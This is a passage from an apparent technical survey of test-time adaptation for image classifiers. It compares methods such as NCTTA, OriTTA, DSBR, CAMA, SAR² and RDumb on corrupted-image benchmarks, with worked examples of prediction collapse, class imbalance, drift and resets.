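Two newer methods assess an image partly by where its features lie relative to the classification head, which stays fixed during adaptation. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of them, NCTTA. Neural collapse, which is unrelated to prediction collapse, is a pattern late in ordinary training in which the features of each class gather tightly around their mean and line up with the head's weights for that class.

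Let h be an image's feature vector and w_c the head's weight vector for class c. Chen and colleagues measure how far apart their directions are:

d_c = ‖ h/‖h‖ − w_c/‖w_c‖ ‖

The distance is zero when the two vectors point the same way. For misclassified images, the features lay further from the true class's weights than from the predicted class's, as expected, because the head picks the class whose weights best match the features. This gap widened as Gaussian noise or snow became more severe. A wider gap means a larger error, which is harder for a small update to correct.

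NCTTA cannot know the true class, so it picks one or more likely classes. It scores each class by a weighted average of its predicted probability and its closeness to the image's features, then takes the k classes with the highest scores as the target set T. The alignment loss is

L_NC = −log [ (1/k) Σ_{c∈T} exp(cos(h, w_c)) / Σ_c exp(cos(h, w_c)) ]

NCTTA combines the entropy loss with a loss that pulls the features towards the weights of the chosen classes and away from those of the other classes. It skips high-entropy images and counts an image more heavily when its prediction is confident and its features align well with the class weights.

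Chen and colleagues tested it on a ViT-B/16 with a frozen accuracy of 38.9%. This is a different checkpoint from the one that scored 29.9%, so the accuracies can be compared only within the table. The last column gives the largest spread between runs on any corruption in the batch test.

| Method | Batches | One image per update | Largest spread, batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 38.9% | 38.9% | none |
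| Tent | 51.9% | 49.2% | ±12.6 points |
| EATA | 63.9% | 53.0% | ±0.5 points |
| SAR | 54.0% | 45.5% | ±10.3 points |
| DeYO | 63.5% | 55.8% | ±0.4 points |
| NCTTA | 66.5% | 59.7% | ±0.4 points |

NCTTA has the highest mean in both tests. SAR barely improves on Tent in batches and does worse than Tent with one image per update, the reverse of what Niu and colleagues found. The ranking therefore depends on the checkpoint and settings as well as the methods.

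NCTTA's alignment loss, entropy limit and per-image weights work much better together than separately. Adding the alignment loss to Tent raised accuracy from 51.1% to 54.8%, adding the entropy limit raised it to 57.3%, and adding the per-image weights raised it to 66.5%. Without the alignment loss, the limit and weights together reached only 53.2%.

### OriTTA: fixed targets for single images

OriTTA, Hwang and colleagues' method, drops the entropy loss. Instead, it uses the fixed classification head to set a target for each class before any test image arrives.

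OriTTA first makes a synthetic image for each class. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the model classifies the image as that class. It then chooses a central point ω in feature space, close to the average of the synthetic images' features and where the classes have similar scores. With w̄ as the mean of the head's weight vectors, each class gets a direction and an ideal point:

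v_c = (w_c − w̄)/‖w_c − w̄‖, μ_c = ω + s v_c

The distance s is the median distance of the synthetic images' features from ω.

During use, an image affects the main losses only if its features lie inside a cone around its predicted class's direction and are among roughly the 20% closest to that class's ideal point. One loss pulls the features towards the direction v_c, and another pulls them inward if they are too far from ω. OriTTA also stores one image per class and regularly moves their features back towards their ideal points. If the model assigns more than a quarter of the stored images to one class, OriTTA restores the original weights.

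OriTTA still uses entropy, but only to decide which images to store, with EATA's limit of 0.4 ln K. But it still relies on the predicted class being correct, so a misclassified image that passes these tests would update the model in the wrong direction.

Hwang and colleagues updated a ViT-B/16 after every image and restored its weights before each corruption. They ran each method with ten random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. SaTeen, another 2026 method, compares each image with a copy whose structure it has disrupted.

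| Method | Shuffled classes | One class after another |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 51.0% ± 0.1 | 51.1% ± 0.2 |
| EATA, without its penalty | 62.2% ± 0.1 | 45.6% ± 0.1 |
| SAR | 57.8% ± 0.3 | 44.6% ± 0.4 |
| DeYO | 62.9% ± 0.6 | 62.9% ± 1.1 |
| ReCAP | 65.0% ± 0.7 | 64.0% ± 1.6 |
| SaTeen | 64.7% ± 0.8 | 65.0% ± 1.2 |
| OriTTA | 65.6% ± 0.1 | 66.2% ± 0.1 |

OriTTA's lead on this transformer is small. With shuffled classes, it is 0.6 points ahead of ReCAP, which is less than ReCAP's standard deviation. Its advantage in consistency is clearer. Hwang and colleagues found much larger leads on convolutional networks, and they attribute the narrow lead here to layer norm, which already keeps most of the other methods fairly stable.

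Experimental settings can affect accuracy more than the choice between these methods. Hwang and colleagues followed the SAR experiments in choosing a checkpoint, yet EATA reached 62.2% in their shuffled test and 46.6% when Niu and colleagues updated after every image. The missing penalty or a different learning rate may explain the difference.

Even ten seeds can give a poor picture of rare failures, so Hwang and colleagues ran 100 seeds on severe fog with a ResNet-50 that uses group norm. Accuracy fell below 5% in 66% of DeYO's runs and 33% of ReCAP's, but in none with EATA, SAR or OriTTA. ReCAP's mean accuracy was 39.2%, higher than SAR's 33.2%, but almost none of ReCAP's runs were close to its mean. They either failed nearly completely or scored well above it. For someone who will deploy a model once, SAR could be the safer choice despite its lower average. Hwang and colleagues ran the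 100-seed test only on the ResNet, although a vision transformer would be more relevant here.

### Can high-entropy images help?

Nielen and colleagues object that high-entropy images are not always harmful and that discarding them is wasteful when data is scarce, as in medical imaging. They also note that the limits depend on the dataset and the model. Press and colleagues' exclusion experiment supports the objection. Tent kept most of its gain when it adapted only to images it had initially misclassified, which tended to have high entropy.

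The best evidence for filtering is the ViT-Base result on mixed corruptions, where the entropy limit alone raised accuracy from 16.5% to 55.2%. Together, the discarded images did far more harm than good, perhaps by strengthening the model's initial prediction bias, though some of them would probably have helped.

Other results are less favourable. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, adding an entropy limit to Tent raised accuracy only from 51.1% to 52.3%. With the alignment loss alone, the limit reduced accuracy from 53.2% to 51.4%. ReCAP, the most accurate of the four filtering methods on ViT-Base, is also the most permissive. Hwang and colleagues list its entropy margins as 0.7 ln K and 0.8 ln K, or 4.8 and 5.5 on ImageNet, compared with 2.76 for EATA and SAR. ReCAP differs from EATA and SAR in other ways too, so its higher accuracy doesn't prove that the extra images help, but it does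 show that a strict limit isn't necessary for high accuracy.

A filter can even contribute to collapse. In the earlier example, the pathology model classifies 85% of images as normal and 15% as tumour, and an update shifts every image's logit difference by the same amount. When the differences were +1 and −1, every image had an entropy of 0.58. This is above EATA's limit of 0.28, so the model would learn from none of the images and stay as it was.

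Now suppose the model is more confident, with differences of +3 and −3. Every image has an entropy of 0.19 and passes the filter. The normal images form the larger group and outweigh the tumour images, so the updates make the tumour predictions less certain. After eight updates at a step size of 1, the tumour images exceed the entropy limit and the filter removes them. Only the normal images still contribute, and after about 80 updates the model classifies everything as normal. Without the filter, the tumour images would keep counteracting the normal ones, and their logit difference would settle at about −1.1, so the model would still classify them as tumours.

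This simplified example shows a possible mechanism rather than a likely outcome. A similar mechanism may contribute to the single-image results on the ViT-B/16, where EATA lost 16.6 points and SAR lost 13.2 when the classes arrived in order instead of shuffled. Both ended below Tent, which has no filter. DeYO and ReCAP also filter images but lost at most one point, so filtering alone cannot explain the drop.

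## Objectives that keep predictions spread across the classes

The filtering methods keep Tent's entropy loss, which a fully collapsed model still minimizes. Other methods change the loss. Most of them use many predictions together to counteract any class that takes too large a share. This often prevents collapse, but it requires some idea of how large a share is too large, and some streams really do consist mostly of one class.

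### Information maximization

Information maximization rewards low entropy in each prediction and high entropy in the average prediction of the batch:

I = H(p̄) − (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i), where p̄ = (1/B) Σ_i p_i

Unlike MEMO, which lowers the entropy of an average over views of one image, information maximization averages over different images and raises that entropy.

Suppose a tumour detector is 95% certain of "normal" for half of a batch and 95% certain of "tumour" for the other half. The mean entropy, which is Tent's loss, is 0.20. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.69, so I = 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. If the detector is instead 95% certain of "normal" for every image, Tent's loss is still 0.20, but the entropy of the average prediction is also 0.20, so I = 0.

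In the earlier pathology example, the model classifies 85% of images as normal. In the first update, the entropy term pushes every image toward "normal" by 0.138 and the batch term pushes back by 0.132, leaving a net push of 0.006 toward "normal". The drift ends once the logit difference has moved by about 0.23, well short of the 1.0 that would turn the tumour predictions into normal ones. Information maximization therefore stops this collapse, but the model still classifies 85% of images as normal.

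The protection weakens as predictions become more alike. The same quantity can be written as

I = (1/B) Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. If all the predictions are identical, each one equals the average and I is zero, whichever class they favour. The push toward a spread-out average then exactly cancels the push toward confidence, and nothing corrects the bias. Kang and Guo show that extreme feature compression leads to this state. Their bound is a worst case, though, because with CLIP's temperature it applies only if all image vectors lie within 0.005 of one direction, and the vectors of real corrupted images are far more spread out.

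A more practical problem is that the batch term can make individual predictions less confident when batches are small. With 64 images and 1,000 classes, confident predictions can cover at most 64 classes, so the entropy of their average cannot exceed ln 64 = 4.16. It can approach the maximum of ln 1,000 = 6.91 only if individual predictions become less confident. Niu and colleagues attribute their mixed results from adding the batch term to Tent to this effect. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, the term raised a ViT-Base's accuracy from 47.9% to 53.8%, but it lowered accuracy on some corruptions where Tent alone had not collapsed.

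Mummadi and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2021, which is to average over earlier batches as well:

p̄_t = 0.9 p̄_{t−1} + 0.1 × (average prediction of the current batch)

The loss includes KL(p̄_t ‖ q), where q is an assumed class distribution. If q is uniform, lowering this term is the same as raising the entropy of p̄_t. A single batch no longer has to represent every class.

### DSBR: equal influence for each predicted class

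DSBR (distribution shift bias reduction), from Nielen and colleagues, has no term for the average prediction. It keeps the entropy loss and changes how much each image counts:

L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) / (K · f_i)

Here f_i is the recent frequency of the class that the model predicts for image i. In the fog test on the ResNet-50 with group norm, the model initially predicted "geyser" for 25.5% of the images. At that frequency, each image predicted as "geyser" gets a weight of 1/(1,000 × 0.255), or 0.004, while an image in a class that the model predicts 0.1% of the time gets a weight of 1. The two classes therefore have the same total weight. With these weights, the bias faded over about the first 400 batches.

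The frequencies come from a running average that starts at 1/K for every class:

f_k ← α f_k + (1 − α) × (share of the current batch predicted as class k)

Without the running average, DSBR could not work on single images. The predicted class would always have a frequency of 100%, so every image would get the same weight and the method would reduce to Tent.

Nielen and colleagues tested two values of α on a ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-C at severity 5. A higher α gives older values more weight in the average.

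| Method | Shuffled classes | Mixed corruptions | One image per update | One class after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 39.8% | 39.8% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 51.9% | 33.1% | 51.7% | 53.0% |
| DeYO | 61.8% | 53.6% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| DSBR, α = 0.9 | 64.4% | 59.5% | 55.9% | 42.2% |
| DSBR, α = 0.99 | 64.9% | 60.9% | 58.2% | 56.2% |

DSBR beats DeYO by 7.3 points on mixed corruptions, without discarding any images, but DeYO is better when each batch contains few classes.

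On the hospital data, DSBR raised the ViT-B/16's average balanced accuracy from 87.0% to 95.6%, and none of the hospital pairs collapsed. It did not help on brain scans with three types of tumour, where a small three-dimensional vision transformer's accuracy fell from 37.2% to 36.5%, though both figures are close to the 33% expected from guessing.

Reweighting does not rule out collapse, because a fully collapsed model has zero loss under any weights. DSBR makes the collapsed state harder to reach, but that state remains a minimum of the loss.

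### CAMA: a target for the average prediction

CAMA (calibrated anti-collapse marginal alignment), the method of Kang and Guo, does rule out complete collapse as a minimum, at least in the worst case they analyse. Its loss amounts to

L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) + λ KL(p̄ ‖ π)

where π is a reference distribution over the classes and λ sets how strongly the average prediction must match it. With a uniform reference and λ = 1, this is information maximization apart from a constant.

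The role of λ is clearest when every image gets the same prediction p, the case in which information maximization gives no protection. With a uniform reference, the loss becomes

L = (1 − λ) H(p) + λ log K

If λ is below 1, the loss is lowest when p puts all its probability on one class. If λ is 1, every p gives the same loss. If λ is above 1, the loss is lowest when p is uniform. Kang and Guo generalize this to any reference distribution that gives every class some probability. They prove that when λ exceeds 1 and all predictions are identical, the loss has only one minimum, which also gives every class some probability.

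CAMA estimates the reference before it adapts, from the first 600 images on the CIFAR benchmarks and the first 1,024 on ImageNet-C:

1. The frozen model ranks all the classes for each image.
2. Each class gets a score of 1/rank, and the scores for one image are rescaled to add up to one.
3. Averaging over the images gives a score s_k for each class.
4. The reference is π_k ∝ (s_k + 0.05)^0.1, which greatly reduces the differences between classes.

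Ranks are useful because corruption can turn a slight lead for one class into near certainty without changing the order of the classes. When Kang and Guo used the model's average probabilities as the reference instead, CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 23.4% on ImageNet-C, below the frozen model's 24.5%. With the rank-based reference, it reached 34.9%.

The weight λ starts as the ratio between the gradient norms of the two loss terms, so that neither dominates. CAMA then multiplies the amount by which this ratio exceeds 1 by B/(B + K − 1), where B is the batch size and K is the number of classes, because a small batch gives a poor estimate of the average over many classes. This factor is 0.96 for CIFAR-10-C with 200 images per batch and 0.06 for ImageNet-C with 64.

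The resulting weight averaged 4.2 on CIFAR-10-C and stayed between 1.00 and 1.15 on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, where the reference is nearly uniform and the weight is close to 1, CAMA is almost the same as information maximization. CAMA's gains there suggest that the older objective works well on CLIP, despite its weakness in the limiting case.

Kang and Guo compared CAMA with Tent on the seven models from their collapse tests. The table gives mean accuracy at severity 5, with 5,000 images per corruption for ImageNet-C. The first four models use vision transformers.

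| Model | CIFAR-10-C: frozen / Tent / CAMA | ImageNet-C: frozen / Tent / CAMA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.2% / 62.0% / 79.5% | 24.5% / 25.2% / 34.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 59.0% / 59.9% / 78.4% | 27.9% / 28.7% / 37.2% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.9% / 84.5% / 87.3% | 31.5% / 33.0% / 39.9% |
| EVA-CLIP B/16 | 81.1% / 81.7% / 90.7% | 37.0% / 38.3% / 50.4% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 64.2% / 41.5% / 78.6% | 27.2% / 12.3% / 38.6% |
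| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.1% / 12.1% / 58.3% | 11.2% / 7.3% / 21.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 42.5% / 13.0% / 64.0% | 15.2% / 9.8% / 24.7% |

CAMA was the most accurate method in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, including those with CIFAR-100-C. The exception was ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10-C, where ClipTTA, which replaces the entropy loss with a contrastive one, reached 66.5% accuracy. CAMA also kept the share of predictions going to the most-predicted class within 5.4 points of that class's true share on every corruption.

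CAMA also works on ordinary classifiers. For a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the corrupted images was 81.0% without adaptation, 82.8% with Tent and 90.5% with CAMA.

Spreading predictions across the classes is not enough by itself. When Kang and Guo kept only the term that pulls the average prediction toward its target, the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C fell to 16.4%, well below that of the frozen model. A model can satisfy this term by spreading wrong answers evenly across the classes, so the entropy term is still needed to make use of the differences between images.

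### SAR²: balance among the features

SAR², from Niu and colleagues, adds two penalties to SAR's loss, one on feature redundancy R (features that vary together) and one on feature inequity I (an average feature vector that leans toward particular classes):

L = L_SAR + a R + b I

In a class-ordered stream, computing these penalties on the current images would penalize the model for correct features. If a batch contains 64 buses, their features should be similar and their average should match the bus class. SAR² therefore stores a feature bank with one centre for each predicted class. Each batch moves the centres of its predicted classes toward their current mean features and leaves the others unchanged. The penalties apply to the centres, so a class with 64 recent images counts no more than a class with one. SAR² updates the model only when at least 100 classes have a centre.

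Inequity resembles the batch term of information maximization, but it averages features before classifying them instead of averaging predictions. Averaging the features first does not penalize confidence. Suppose ten class centres each have a logit of 9 for their own class and 0 for the other nine. The model is 99.9% certain about every centre, but the average features have a logit of 0.9 for all ten classes, so inequity is zero.

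In a direct comparison on ViT-Base with shuffled classes, Tent alone scored 47.9%, Tent with the batch term 53.8%, and Tent with the inequity penalty 59.3%. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy also shrank, from 22.3 points with Tent alone to 8.2 with the batch term and 4.9 with the inequity penalty.

The two penalties help separately and work best together, as these results for ViT-Base at severity 5 show:

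| Loss | One class after another | Mixed corruptions | One image per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 58.0% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| SAR with redundancy | 63.8% | 60.3% | 64.2% |
| SAR with inequity | 63.3% | 58.9% | 61.1% |
| SAR with both (SAR²) | 64.6% | 61.2% | 67.4% |

SAR² leads ReCAP, the best filtering method in these tests, by 1.6 to 1.8 points. The gap is much larger on some corruptions, such as shot noise, where SAR² reached 54.5% when the images were ordered by class, 16 points above ReCAP. On a ResNet-50 with group norm, SAR² takes about twice as long as SAR.

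The redundancy term helps more than the inequity term on all three tests, even though it doesn't measure class balance. Part of the benefit of SAR² therefore comes from features that separate the classes better rather than from spreading predictions more evenly.

### COME and ranked entropy minimization

Two other methods slow the rise in confidence without comparing how often the model predicts each class. COME (Zhang et al., 2025) replaces the entropy loss with one based on a Dirichlet distribution, which covers possible sets of class probabilities and so can represent doubt about the probabilities themselves.

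The usual construction starts with an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class, for example exp(z_k). With S = K + Σ_k e_k, it defines

b_k = e_k / S and u = K / S

The beliefs b_k and the uncertainty u sum to one. Suppose the evidence for dog, cat and fox is 90, 5 and 2. Then S is 100, the belief in "dog" is 0.90 and the uncertainty is 0.03. If the evidence is a hundred times weaker, at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02, the belief in "dog" falls to 0.23 and the uncertainty rises to 0.76. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.93 in both cases, because it depends only on the ratios between the evidence values.

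According to Nielen and colleagues, COME gives less weight to predictions with little evidence. This is a gradual version of filtering and shares a weakness with it. If corruption makes the model strongly favour one class, its predictions of that class may have plenty of evidence and still be wrong.

Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, limit confidence by comparing each image with harder versions of itself. Their method finds the patches that a vision transformer's class token attends to most, which usually contain the object, and hides a growing share of them. As more of the object disappears, error and entropy both rise.

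For each pair in this series, let x_i be the version with less hidden and x_j the one with more. The method combines two losses:

- The consistency loss is the cross-entropy that pulls the prediction for x_j toward the prediction for x_i, which it treats as fixed.
- The ranking loss is max(0, H(x_i) − H(x_j) + m), which keeps the entropy of the clearer version at least a margin m below that of the harder one.

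Suppose the margin is 0.10 and the entropies are 1.45 for the full image and 1.50 for the masked one. The ranking loss is 0.05, and updates lower the full-image entropy until it reaches 1.40. The loss is then zero and the updates stop, whereas Tent would keep lowering the entropy toward zero. The ranking loss lowers the full-image entropy further only if the masked prediction becomes more confident, which requires the model to learn from the object's surroundings.

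Han and colleagues adapted a vision transformer to the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C in sequence, without resetting it between corruptions. Mean error was 55.8% for the frozen model, 51.0% with Tent, 45.2% with SAR and 39.2% with their method. Training on the true labels gave 35.7%, so their method achieved most of the improvement that came from using labels.

However, the method does not remove the collapsed state. A model that gives the same output for every version of every image violates the ranking, but once that output puts nearly all the probability on one class, both losses have almost no gradient and cannot move the model out of collapse.

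### When the stream itself is unbalanced

A skew in the predictions is an error only if the true classes of the images are not skewed the same way. A model might correctly predict "geyser" for a quarter of the images from a camera beside a geyser field. Fog could cause the model to predict "geyser" just as often by mistake, and we cannot tell the two cases apart from the predicted frequencies alone.

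When classes arrive in order, each one dominates briefly, and a correction with a short memory treats this temporary imbalance as bias. Suppose DSBR with α = 0.9 starts on a batch of 64 bus images, and the model classifies 60 correctly and assigns the other four to four different classes. Each correct prediction gets a weight of about 0.011 and each error about 0.41, so the four errors together outweigh the 60 correct predictions, 1.62 to 0.63. With the longer memory of α = 0.99, the correct predictions outweigh the errors, 5.8 to 3.5. This may explain why the longer memory raised the ViT-B/16's accuracy on class-ordered data from 42.2% to 56.2%. Both figures are well below DSBR's results on shuffled classes, whereas Tent's accuracy hardly changed with class order.

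CAMA is more sensitive to class order, because its loss penalizes a batch with few classes. On a strongly class-ordered version of CIFAR-10-C, its accuracy with CLIP ViT-B/16 was 56.0%, below the frozen model's 61.2%. Kang and Guo added a buffer of 600 past images and mixed up to 200 of them into each batch, which raised accuracy to 67.2%. On CIFAR-100-C, the same ordering lowered accuracy only from 48.8% to 46.6% without the buffer, probably because each batch still contained many classes. SAR² handles class-ordered batches with its feature bank, and it reached its 64.6% on batches that each contained one or two classes.

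High accuracy on a class-ordered stream can also be misleading. ROID, another adaptation method, corrects its predictions for the current mix of classes. In tests by Nielen and colleagues, its accuracy with a ViT-B/16 was 64.6% when the classes were shuffled and 86.4% when they arrived in order. The images were no clearer in the second test, so the higher accuracy probably came from the correction using the class order. With one image per update, ROID's accuracy was 0.1%.

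These ordered streams still contain every class about equally often overall, so a longer memory brings the average closer to balance. A longer memory would not help in a clinic where tumours are always rare.

Suppose 90% of a clinic's images are normal and 10% show tumours, and the model classifies all of them correctly with certainty. Its mutual information I is 0.33. Relabelling 40% of all the images from normal to tumour would raise I to its maximum of 0.69. Information maximization therefore ranks a model with 40% errors above a perfect one. Predictions that are already certain produce almost no gradient, so adaptation would probably leave the perfect model unchanged, but a model that is uncertain about some normal images could switch them to "tumour".

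CAMA's estimated reference would not prevent this. For the same clinic, the four steps above give a reference of about 51% normal and 49% tumour, because the last step removes nearly all of the difference. Kang and Guo found that their reference did about as well as the true class distribution on CIFAR-10-C (79.5% against 79.6%), but the true distribution there is uniform, so the result does not show that the reference can match the class distribution of an unbalanced stream.

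DSBR carries less of this risk. Correct and certain predictions have zero loss whatever their frequencies, so the loss does not push them toward balance. But each image the model classifies as a tumour, including false alarms, would count nine times as much as one it classifies as normal. The loss is also zero for a model that has collapsed to predicting one class with certainty, so DSBR does not correct the collapse.

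Balanced accuracy, which Nielen and colleagues report, can hide the damage because it ignores how rare a class is. If 1% of images show tumours, and a model finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the normal images, its balanced accuracy is 85%, even though about 96% of its tumour predictions are wrong.

Someone who knows the true class frequencies can avoid forcing the predictions toward balance. The loss of Mummadi and colleagues accepts any distribution as its target q, so a clinic could set q to 90% and 10% based on its own records. That target would become wrong if the mix of patients changed, for example if the clinic began to receive referrals of suspected cancer.

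## Adapting for a long time: drift, forgetting and resets

Most of the results so far come from models that were reset to their original weights before each new corruption. A model in a camera that runs for months has no such resets, so it keeps the effects of every update, including the bad ones. Without labels, nobody can tell which updates were bad.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, split each update of the weights θ into two parts:

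θ_n = θ_{n−1} + d_n + ε_n

Here d_n is the step that the true labels would have produced, and ε_n is the error that comes from learning without them. Once the model has adjusted to the current conditions, d_n is small, but the errors continue. If they have a typical length s and point in unrelated directions, their sum grows as s√n, reaching about 10s after 100 updates and 100s after 10,000. If they share a direction, for example because they all push the model towards one class, the sum grows as s·n. Errors also cause further errors, because a damaged model makes worse predictions and then learns from them.

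Vray, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *ReservoirTTA* that the parameters' variance grows linearly with time under methods such as ETA, which is EATA without its penalty on weight changes. Unrelated errors would produce this pattern as they add up.

Carrying weights forward can do three kinds of harm:

- Drift: accuracy falls on the images arriving now, even though they are no harder than before.
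- Forgetting: accuracy falls on clean images or on earlier conditions, which nobody notices until those return.
- Slow recovery: after conditions change, the model makes extra errors until it has adjusted.

Maharana and colleagues point out that forgetting in a deployed model means losing the general ability that someone checked before deployment, with no original data to retrain on. In ordinary continual learning, forgetting means losing skill at a task the model trained on earlier, and the model can often retrain on stored examples.

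### A benchmark long enough to show the failures

The usual long test joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5 into one stream of 750,000 images. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argued that this stream, CIN-C, is too short. Its difficulty also jumps from one corruption to the next, which makes a slow decline in accuracy hard to see. Its conditions change abruptly, whereas dusk or a dirty lens develops gradually.

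Their replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), has 7.5 million images per run, or about 117,000 updates with batches of 64. Every image carries two corruptions, each with a severity between 0 and 5 in steps of 0.25. To move from motion blur to Gaussian noise, the generator repeatedly lowers the blur or raises the noise by one step, choosing whichever keeps the difficulty closest to a target.

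Press and colleagues measured difficulty by running a frozen ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every combination of corruptions and severities, more than 463 million images in all. They set three difficulty levels, at which this network classifies about 34%, 17% and 2% of images correctly. Each level has nine runs, one for each combination of three corruption orders and three speeds of change. Although they calibrated difficulty with a ResNet, a frozen vision transformer's accuracy also stays steady within a run.

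The two benchmarks lead to different conclusions about the same methods. The table gives accuracy on CIN-C and on CCC at medium difficulty. RDumb, described below, is ETA with a scheduled reset. Its ViT-B/16 accuracy on CIN-C is EATA's accuracy plus RDumb's reported lead of 10.9 points.

| Model | Method | CIN-C | CCC, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Frozen | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
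| ResNet-50 | CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ResNet-50 | EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50 | RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Frozen | 40.1% | 42.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | EATA | 44.4% | 38.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | RDumb | 55.3% | 50.2% |

On the transformer, EATA beat the frozen model by 4.3 points in the shorter test but fell 3.5 points below it in the longer one. Strengthening EATA's penalty did not help. At the hardest level, EATA raised the accuracy of all six convolutional networks that Press and colleagues tried but lowered the accuracy of all three transformer-based models, including the ViT-B/16, which fell from 22.0% to 8.6%.

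CCC differs from CIN-C in more than length, so this comparison cannot show that length alone causes the failures. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) proposed a cleaner test, which repeats the same conditions so that any decline between visits must come from the model. Sójka and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 that learned from a slowly changing copy of itself. Its accuracy was 27.3% over one pass through the ImageNet-C sequence but averaged 7.9% over 20 passes, below the frozen model's 18.0%.

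Failure can come much sooner when a model updates after every image. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) normally restores the prompt after each image, but Huang and colleagues removed these resets when applying it to a CLIP ViT-B/16. Accuracy was good over the first 500 images, fell below 10% within 2,000, and ended near 3%. Resetting at intervals slowed the decline, and longer intervals gave worse results. The images were probably the natural photographs of ImageNet-A, in which case this kind of failure would not require lasting corruption.

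### Adapting to one corruption and forgetting others

A model can do well on its current images and still become less useful. The paper introducing ROID, which corrects its predictions for the current mix of classes, measures this on a ResNet-50. The network adapts to 40,000 images with a single corruption and is then tested on 10,000 other images, with each of the 15 corruptions and without any. The experiment uses two learning rates, one ten times the other.

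The table shows how many points the higher rate added to or removed from the error after adaptation to glass blur. The first column of results is for Tent, weighted to favour confident and varied predictions. The second adds ROID's averaging with the model's original weights, and the third is for training on the true labels.

| Test images | Weighted Tent | With averaging | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
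| Glass blur | −7.9 | −5.3 | −8.1 |
| Defocus blur | −4.5 | −2.8 | −6.0 |
| Fog | +5.9 | +1.1 | +4.4 |
| Contrast | +5.0 | +1.2 | +2.8 |
| Clean | +5.0 | +1.0 | +2.9 |

Stronger adaptation helped on glass blur and the similar defocus blur, but it made the network worse on fog and clean photographs. Wrong predictions cannot fully explain this, because training on correct labels had the same effect. A network that sees only glass blur for a long time becomes specialised in it. Similarly, a camera's network that specialises in images from a dirty lens will be less accurate after the lens is cleaned than if it had not adapted.

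The same developers also alternated corrupted images with clean ones. CoTTA's error on the clean images rose after each corruption. EATA largely prevented this with the help of some original data, while ROID almost recovered the frozen model's clean accuracy without using any original data. These results are again for a ResNet-50, and a transformer in which only the layer norms are updated may forget at a different rate.

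### Scheduled resets

RDumb restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates, regardless of the model's state. With batches of 64, that is once every 64,000 images, or about 117 times in a CCC run. Each reset removes any errors and forgetting that have built up since the last one, but the model must then adapt again from the beginning.

On a ResNet-50 this price is small. Press and colleagues found that ETA reached its highest accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. An interval of 1,000 updates therefore leaves most of the time for working near the peak. They tried several intervals on four corruptions that are not among the usual 15:

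| Updates between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |

Resetting too often is worse than resetting too rarely, at least for intervals of up to 2,000 updates. A vision transformer may need a longer interval, because in the tests by Baek and colleagues, Tent made most of its gain on a ViT-Base after the first 5,000 images.

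A fixed reset schedule has two further weaknesses. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) examined both on a ResNet-50 in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. The first is that a reset throws away useful learning. When they repeated four hard corruptions 20 times, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.3% on the first visit to 38.0% on the last, but with scheduled resets it rose only from 35.6% to 35.8%.

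The second weakness of scheduled resets is their timing. At the hardest level of CCC, they raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% when the corruption changed at regular intervals, but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% when Lim and colleagues varied how long each corruption lasted.

Lim and colleagues' own method, ASR (adaptive and selective reset), restores the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated. It averages the logits of a batch, converts the average to probabilities p̂ and computes

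C = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c

This is the negative of the entropy, so it rises as the batch leans toward fewer classes. When C exceeds its own moving average C̄, ASR resets a share of the layers, counting back from the output:

r = r_0 + λ (C − C̄)

r_0 is the smallest share, and λ sets how quickly the share grows. With 15 layers and r = 0.5, ASR resets the last eight. Lim and colleagues start at the output because earlier work found that damage from wrong labels begins there. A penalty then pulls important parameters back toward values from before the reset. Over the 20 visits, ROID with ASR rose from 35.7% to 43.0%, so the model can avoid collapse and still build on what it learned.

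### Averaging with the original weights

ROID replaces the sudden reset with a small correction after every update:

θ ← α θ + (1 − α) θ_0

θ_0 stands for the original weights. With α = 0.99, each correction removes 1% of the accumulated change. Suppose every update pushes the weights a distance s in the same direction. Without averaging, the change grows forever. With it, the change levels off at αs/(1 − α), or 99s, because at that point the correction removes as much as the update adds.

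This ceiling also limits useful changes. In the ROID paper, a ViT-B/16 on a continual ImageNet-C stream had an error of 47.4% with α = 0.999 and 46.7% with α = 0.995. With α = 0.95, which allows a total change of only 19s, the error rose to about 51%. The method adds little overhead, since it needs only a copy of the original normalization parameters.

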